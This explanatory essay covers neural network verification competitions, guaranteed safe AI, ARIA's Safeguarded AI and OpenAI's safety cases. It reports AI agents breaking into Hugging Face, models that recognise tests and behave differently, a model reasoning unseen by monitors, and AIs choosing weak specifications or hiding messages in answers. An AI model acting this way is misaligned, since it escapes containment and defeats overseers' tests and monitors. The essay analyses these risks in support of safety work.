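A false proof can be more dangerous than no answer, so the competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Vibecheck none.

The tool Agate gave 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The ACAS Xu results support this explanation, since 47 of those problems had counterexamples and Agate got 46 problems wrong. Each tool's total combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many false proofs the tool gave.

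The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide an input that demonstrates it, but if every tool wrongly reports a proof, nobody notices the error. Two benchmarks help catch such errors. One consists of networks built from 3-SAT problems with known answers, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods.

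Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice. Three tools had incorrect results under the strict rule, and five did when counterexamples were allowed to miss by up to a millionth. The organisers adopted a compromise in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular machine does arithmetic. An aircraft manufacturer would need a proof that covered the rounding on its own flight computer.

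Some tools also give answers that are weaker than proofs. SobolBox reports that a specification holds when a search of sampled inputs suggests it does, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that can be checked independently. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the solver.

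### The gap to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. That language model has 27 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as VGG-16, and the largest language models are bigger still.

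The gap is wider when the comparison is limited to transformers, the type of network used for language models. Transformers combine numbers in more complicated ways than a plain ReLU network. The competition's benchmark for small vision transformers has two networks with at most 76,000 parameters each, so the model on Willison's laptop is about 350,000 times larger. The designers also replaced one of the usual transformer steps with a simpler one to make verification easier.

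The sentence-classifier benchmark avoids this problem by verifying only a small part of the system. Its designers wanted to check whether a chatbot would recognise when a user asks if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. To cover different wordings of the question, the designers generated paraphrases and drew a box around their lists of numbers. The solver tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

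The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. A solver that could handle larger networks would not solve this problem, because no one has precisely described the set of all sentences with the same meaning.

### What to prove about a camera image

Camera images pose the same difficulty, because nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a pedestrian. Such a formula could itself detect pedestrians, leaving little need for a neural network. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state in numbers which situations should make it recommend a turn, because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed.

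Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness. They start with an image *c* that people have labelled, allow each pixel value to change by up to a small amount ε, and require the network to give the same answer:

class(x) = class(c) whenever |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

In some benchmarks ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

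Critics can fairly object that such proofs are weak evidence of safety. A proof for 200 test images doesn't cover the next image from the camera. A solver could check each new image, but nobody would have labelled it, so the proof would show only that small changes to the image wouldn't change the network's answer. A network that confidently mistakes a lorry for the sky could pass this check. Fog, glare or a sticker on a road sign also changes an image far more than these proofs allow.

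Researchers have tried to cover more realistic changes by training a second network to generate the images. In one benchmark, the generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers for other variations in the scene, and produces a camera view that the controller uses to steer. The solver treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, so engineers can write a specification in terms of position and heading. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the chosen inputs, but not real scenes that it can't reproduce, so someone still has to show that the generated images are realistic enough.

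The objection is weaker for networks that don't process images. Engineers can check some controllers over their entire operating range, including neural certificates of the kind used in stability proofs. One benchmark has 12 such problems, with two to six state variables, and three tools solved all of them in 2026. Half of the specifications held and half failed.

Engineers can also prove useful facts without defining the correct answer for every input. Collins Aerospace's benchmark, for example, checks whether a prediction of a part's remaining life moves in the expected direction when a sensor reading changes. A new version of the competition's specification language makes such requirements easier to state by letting engineers compare several runs of a network, or different networks, in one property.

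Proving a property of the network alone may not be enough to show that the whole system is safe. A proof that ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain situation doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how they move after the advice. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) describes a separate competition that deals with the network and the machine together. The solver has to follow the range of possible states through many rounds of control, and errors in its bounds can grow with each round.

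### Use in real systems

Published accounts of these methods do not identify any aircraft or spacecraft in service whose approval depended on such a proof. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified belonged to a prototype. Zakrzewski, who worked for an aerospace supplier, intended his method for a fuel gauge, but his patent and paper do not establish that a certified gauge ever used it.

The Collins benchmark comes closest to a practical use. Its networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last, which could help airlines schedule repairs or inform pilots during a flight. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17, so solvers can handle networks of this size. However, Collins described the benchmark as a use case for "future avionics systems", and some of its specifications cover only small changes around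 recorded data.

Collins and EASA published a joint report on formal methods for trained networks in 2023. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft, so manufacturers have no final aviation standard for presenting proofs about such networks. This may explain the lack of certified examples as much as any weakness in the solvers.

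## What the record implies for current plans to verify AI

A solver can prove that a network's output stays within a range, but not what happens after somebody acts on it. Several groups now want guarantees that cover those effects, for AI systems far more general than a flight controller. Their plans are much like NASA's earlier ones, except that AI can now do work that researchers in 1997 had to do by hand.

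### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave several proposals of this kind a common name and structure. They argue that tests are not enough for powerful AI, because testers can miss serious failures and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They want developers to build:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
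- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and how other drivers might behave. The specification would be a set of rules in order of priority. Monitors would check whether conditions still matched the world model, and a backup with a shorter set of rules would take over if they didn't. The AI could remain a black box, as the complex controller does in Sha's Simplex architecture.

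Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. These are examples from the two ends of their scales:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physics |
| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Comprehensive safety properties in formal language |
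| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this comes to about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The formula also needs a reliable value for ε, which may be hard to get. The F-15 team trained its frozen network on data for the wrong engine nozzles and found out only after the first flights.

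### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

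ARIA divided the work into tools for modelling and proof, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. Nine research teams were to work on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In late 2025 ARIA dropped the machine learning work and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for.

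ARIA then cancelled a second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

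The programme now spends £22 million on eight projects in which AI helps to write proofs for production software and hardware. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA explained in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can keep setting more ambitious goals.

The programme ends in late 2027 and does not yet seem to have put a system with a quantitative safety guarantee into service. Its pharmaceutical supply-chain team, for instance, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains, but is still building and testing tools with companies.

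These changes don't show that the mathematics failed. But the physical applications would have been the hardest test of the world models, because supply chains and power grids depend on people, weather and ageing equipment. The first-round projects will run to completion, and Ammann hopes to return to physical systems later. For now, the programme will produce much more evidence about verified software than about AI acting in the world.

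### Safety cases at OpenAI

AI developers have also borrowed a looser method, the safety case, from aviation and nuclear power. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It can include proofs but doesn't have to.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation would be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

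卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). The safety case has to explain how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how monitors watch it. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

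By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also required one review before its staff could use a new model and another before release. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

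Some of these rules address a complaint Jacklin made in 2008, that developers of adaptive controllers kept no record of their failed attempts. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of everything its agents do in training. But the people with vetoes work for OpenAI, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator.

OpenAI also has to make its argument earlier than a manufacturer would. Aviation regulators want evidence about a network whose weights no longer change, but OpenAI has to argue that a training run will be safe before the trained model exists. Its argument must therefore rest largely on the sandbox and the monitors. OpenAI's 35 seconds is much longer than the tenth of a second that the F-15's limiter allowed in pitch, so the sandbox has to contain the model in the meantime.

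### An argument from history

The aerospace record supports modest expectations for all these plans. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers spent more effort building models than checking them.
2. Engineers got stuck on writing specifications before they reached the limits of proof.
3. Each proof held for a model, and the real machine could differ from it.
4. The systems that entered service were safe mainly because people restricted what they could do and monitors could overrule them.
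5. Verification will therefore give strong results for small, well-defined components, while the safety of general-purpose AI will depend on restrictions and monitoring.

The evidence comes from a few aerospace programmes, and much of it is more than 15 years old. Each premise may no longer be true, and the one about labour has changed the most.

### Proofs without the labour

The Ames group spent about 12 person-weeks in 1997 modelling part of the Remote Agent, and only about one week on the verification. DARPA later showed in its HACMS programme that verified software components, including the core of an operating system, could withstand determined attackers on real systems such as a helicopter with people on board. But Ammann notes that the effort required for proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system.

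AI has now settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, with proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard logic puzzles are to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

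Proofs about software are usually tedious rather than deep, so they should suit AI systems well. AI can also do more of the programming. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. By comparison, the part of the Remote Agent that the Ames group modelled had about 3,000 lines.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the checker may need only a few hundred lines of code written by people. Engineers could examine that code far more easily than the neural network solvers that gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

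Verification that took little effort to repeat might have prevented the 1999 deadlock, which was in code that programmers wrote after the Ames group's study ended. An AI system that modelled and checked the program again after every change would probably have caught the error, since the requirement that no two tasks wait for each other forever is easy to specify. In this respect the history is a poor guide to the future, so supporters of verified software have good reason to try again.

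### Specifications

The conjectures that AI has proved had short statements that experts had examined for decades, but software requirements are rarely that short or well examined. Suppose an AI system has to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in order. A program that deletes every item meets that specification, because an empty list is in order, and the checker would accept the valid proof. Someone has to notice that the specification should also forbid adding, deleting or changing items.

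We have much less evidence that AI systems write faithful specifications than that they write correct proofs. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training one model to translate ordinary mathematical language into formal statements and another to prove them. They would count a translation as correct if the formal statement could be proved and was as useful in other proofs as the original. This test would filter out a lot of nonsense, but a translation that left out a condition might still pass.

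Lahiri calls formalising intent "a grand challenge" in the title of a 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list for the programme. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so ARIA is funding tools that help people write and audit them. She also lists how far the programme's benefits depend on the AI being reliable and aligned as an open question. An AI system that wrote both the specification and the proof could make its task easier by choosing a weak specification, and the proof checker would still accept the proof.

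Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is translating software from C into Rust, a language that prevents many security flaws. The new program must behave like the old one and be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The model of the outside world is small, covering the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. This may be the most promising use of AI-written proofs, although a faithful translation would preserve any mistakes in what the old program was supposed to do.

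AI could also help to improve specifications, such as the vague requirement to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Given two proposed definitions of "flyable", an AI system could generate examples of damage that would leave the aircraft flyable under one definition but not the other. People would still have to choose a definition and decide how much risk to accept. Ammann treats that as partly a political problem, because the people affected should see the choice as legitimate.

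### Can a model cover enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson, the best-known published critic of guaranteed safe AI, makes much the same argument as the third premise. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover. JPL used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the software fail, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

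Dickson thinks the AI threats that matter most are even harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals needed something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

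Supporters reply that their goals are more modest. Martinez Suñe, who now works at ARIA, objected that the 2024 paper does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this would not require simulating a human body, but it would not protect against dangerous sequences that nobody has listed.

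Ammann gives a fuller reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model doesn't have to be precise as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

The method works well when the possibilities have a useful limit. For example, a delivery robot's model might assume only that pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and nothing about their psychology. If the robot needs two seconds to stop, it can guarantee that it will never hit anyone while moving by keeping 6 metres, plus its own stopping distance, from every pedestrian. But it would hardly be able to move in a crowd, and a more useful robot would need stronger assumptions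 about people.

A chatbot is much harder to verify, because a reader could do almost anything with its answer. A model that covered everything a reader might do would rule out nearly every answer. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The model checking team in the K9 rover experiment had the same difficulty on a small scale when its first abstraction of time produced false alarms.

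Hatfield-Dodds also remarked that monitoring an AI system in operation would be pointless if developers had a real guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can check whether events still fit the model. Aircraft engineers would consider it normal to use both a guarantee and a monitor. But he is right that much of the protection would then come from the monitor and the backup, and that the word "guaranteed" obscures this.

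The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Dickson accepts that guarantees about rough approximations might be possible over short periods. Ammann thinks short periods could be enough if a backup controller can always recover the system. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work, and says he would love to see a demonstration project. A working system from ARIA's cancelled round of physical applications might have provided one.

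A proof about software depends on a model of the machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, down to individual sensors and memory devices. That would extend the model to more of the physical world, but the proof would still depend on measurements and manufacturing.

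### Restrictions and monitors for general-purpose AI

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept the fourth premise and have built it into their plans. Ammann recommends a version of Simplex. Simplex should be easier to apply to AI than to aircraft in one respect, because an operator can usually turn off a model in a data centre. But turning off the model doesn't undo an email it has already sent or an attack it has carried out, and turning it off becomes harder once other services depend on it.

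Restricting the system's authority is harder. Perseverance's planner could choose when to carry out an activity but could not invent a new one. A general-purpose assistant is valuable because users can give it tasks its developers never considered. Developers can limit its access to files, networks and money, but they can't list in advance everything it should be allowed to do with the access it has.

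Ammann proposes an unusually strict limit for some tasks. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit of information of its own and could not hide messages in its choice of answer. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the choice among them could carry ten bits. Sorting a list of different numbers has only one correct answer, but writing a program or planning a route has many. The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet this condition.

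Tests are also less informative for current models than for the NASA systems, because current models often suspect that they are being tested. The Remote Agent's ground tests missed the deadlock, but the software could not detect that it was in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, thousands of successful tests may reveal little about what it does at other times. OpenAI therefore asks developers in its guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

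Monitors can watch models during real use, but this too is getting harder. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model works out without writing it down. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

This is one reason Lindsey's team at Anthropic has changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, which would have been the closest thing to a readable design for a trained model. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from what it called "ambitious reverse-engineering", as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic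 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The change resembles what happened on the F-15, where Lyapunov methods gave inconclusive results and the team relied on a limiter instead. The resemblance is only partial, because Lindsey's reasons include urgency as well as difficulty. Real incidents need investigation now, and a complete theory of neural networks would arrive too late to help. The F-15's limiter also enforced fixed numerical bounds, while Anthropic does not yet consider its new monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

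Other researchers think the larger goal is still within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on reading networks directly because it misinterpreted its early evidence. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of the image model that researchers first studied, but he reports that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and interpreting individual neurons is much less than proving something about a whole network.

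Max Tegmark described a way to connect the two in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted the algorithm that a small network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as a Python program. His group then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove the program correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. Because the task was addition, his group already knew exactly what to prove.
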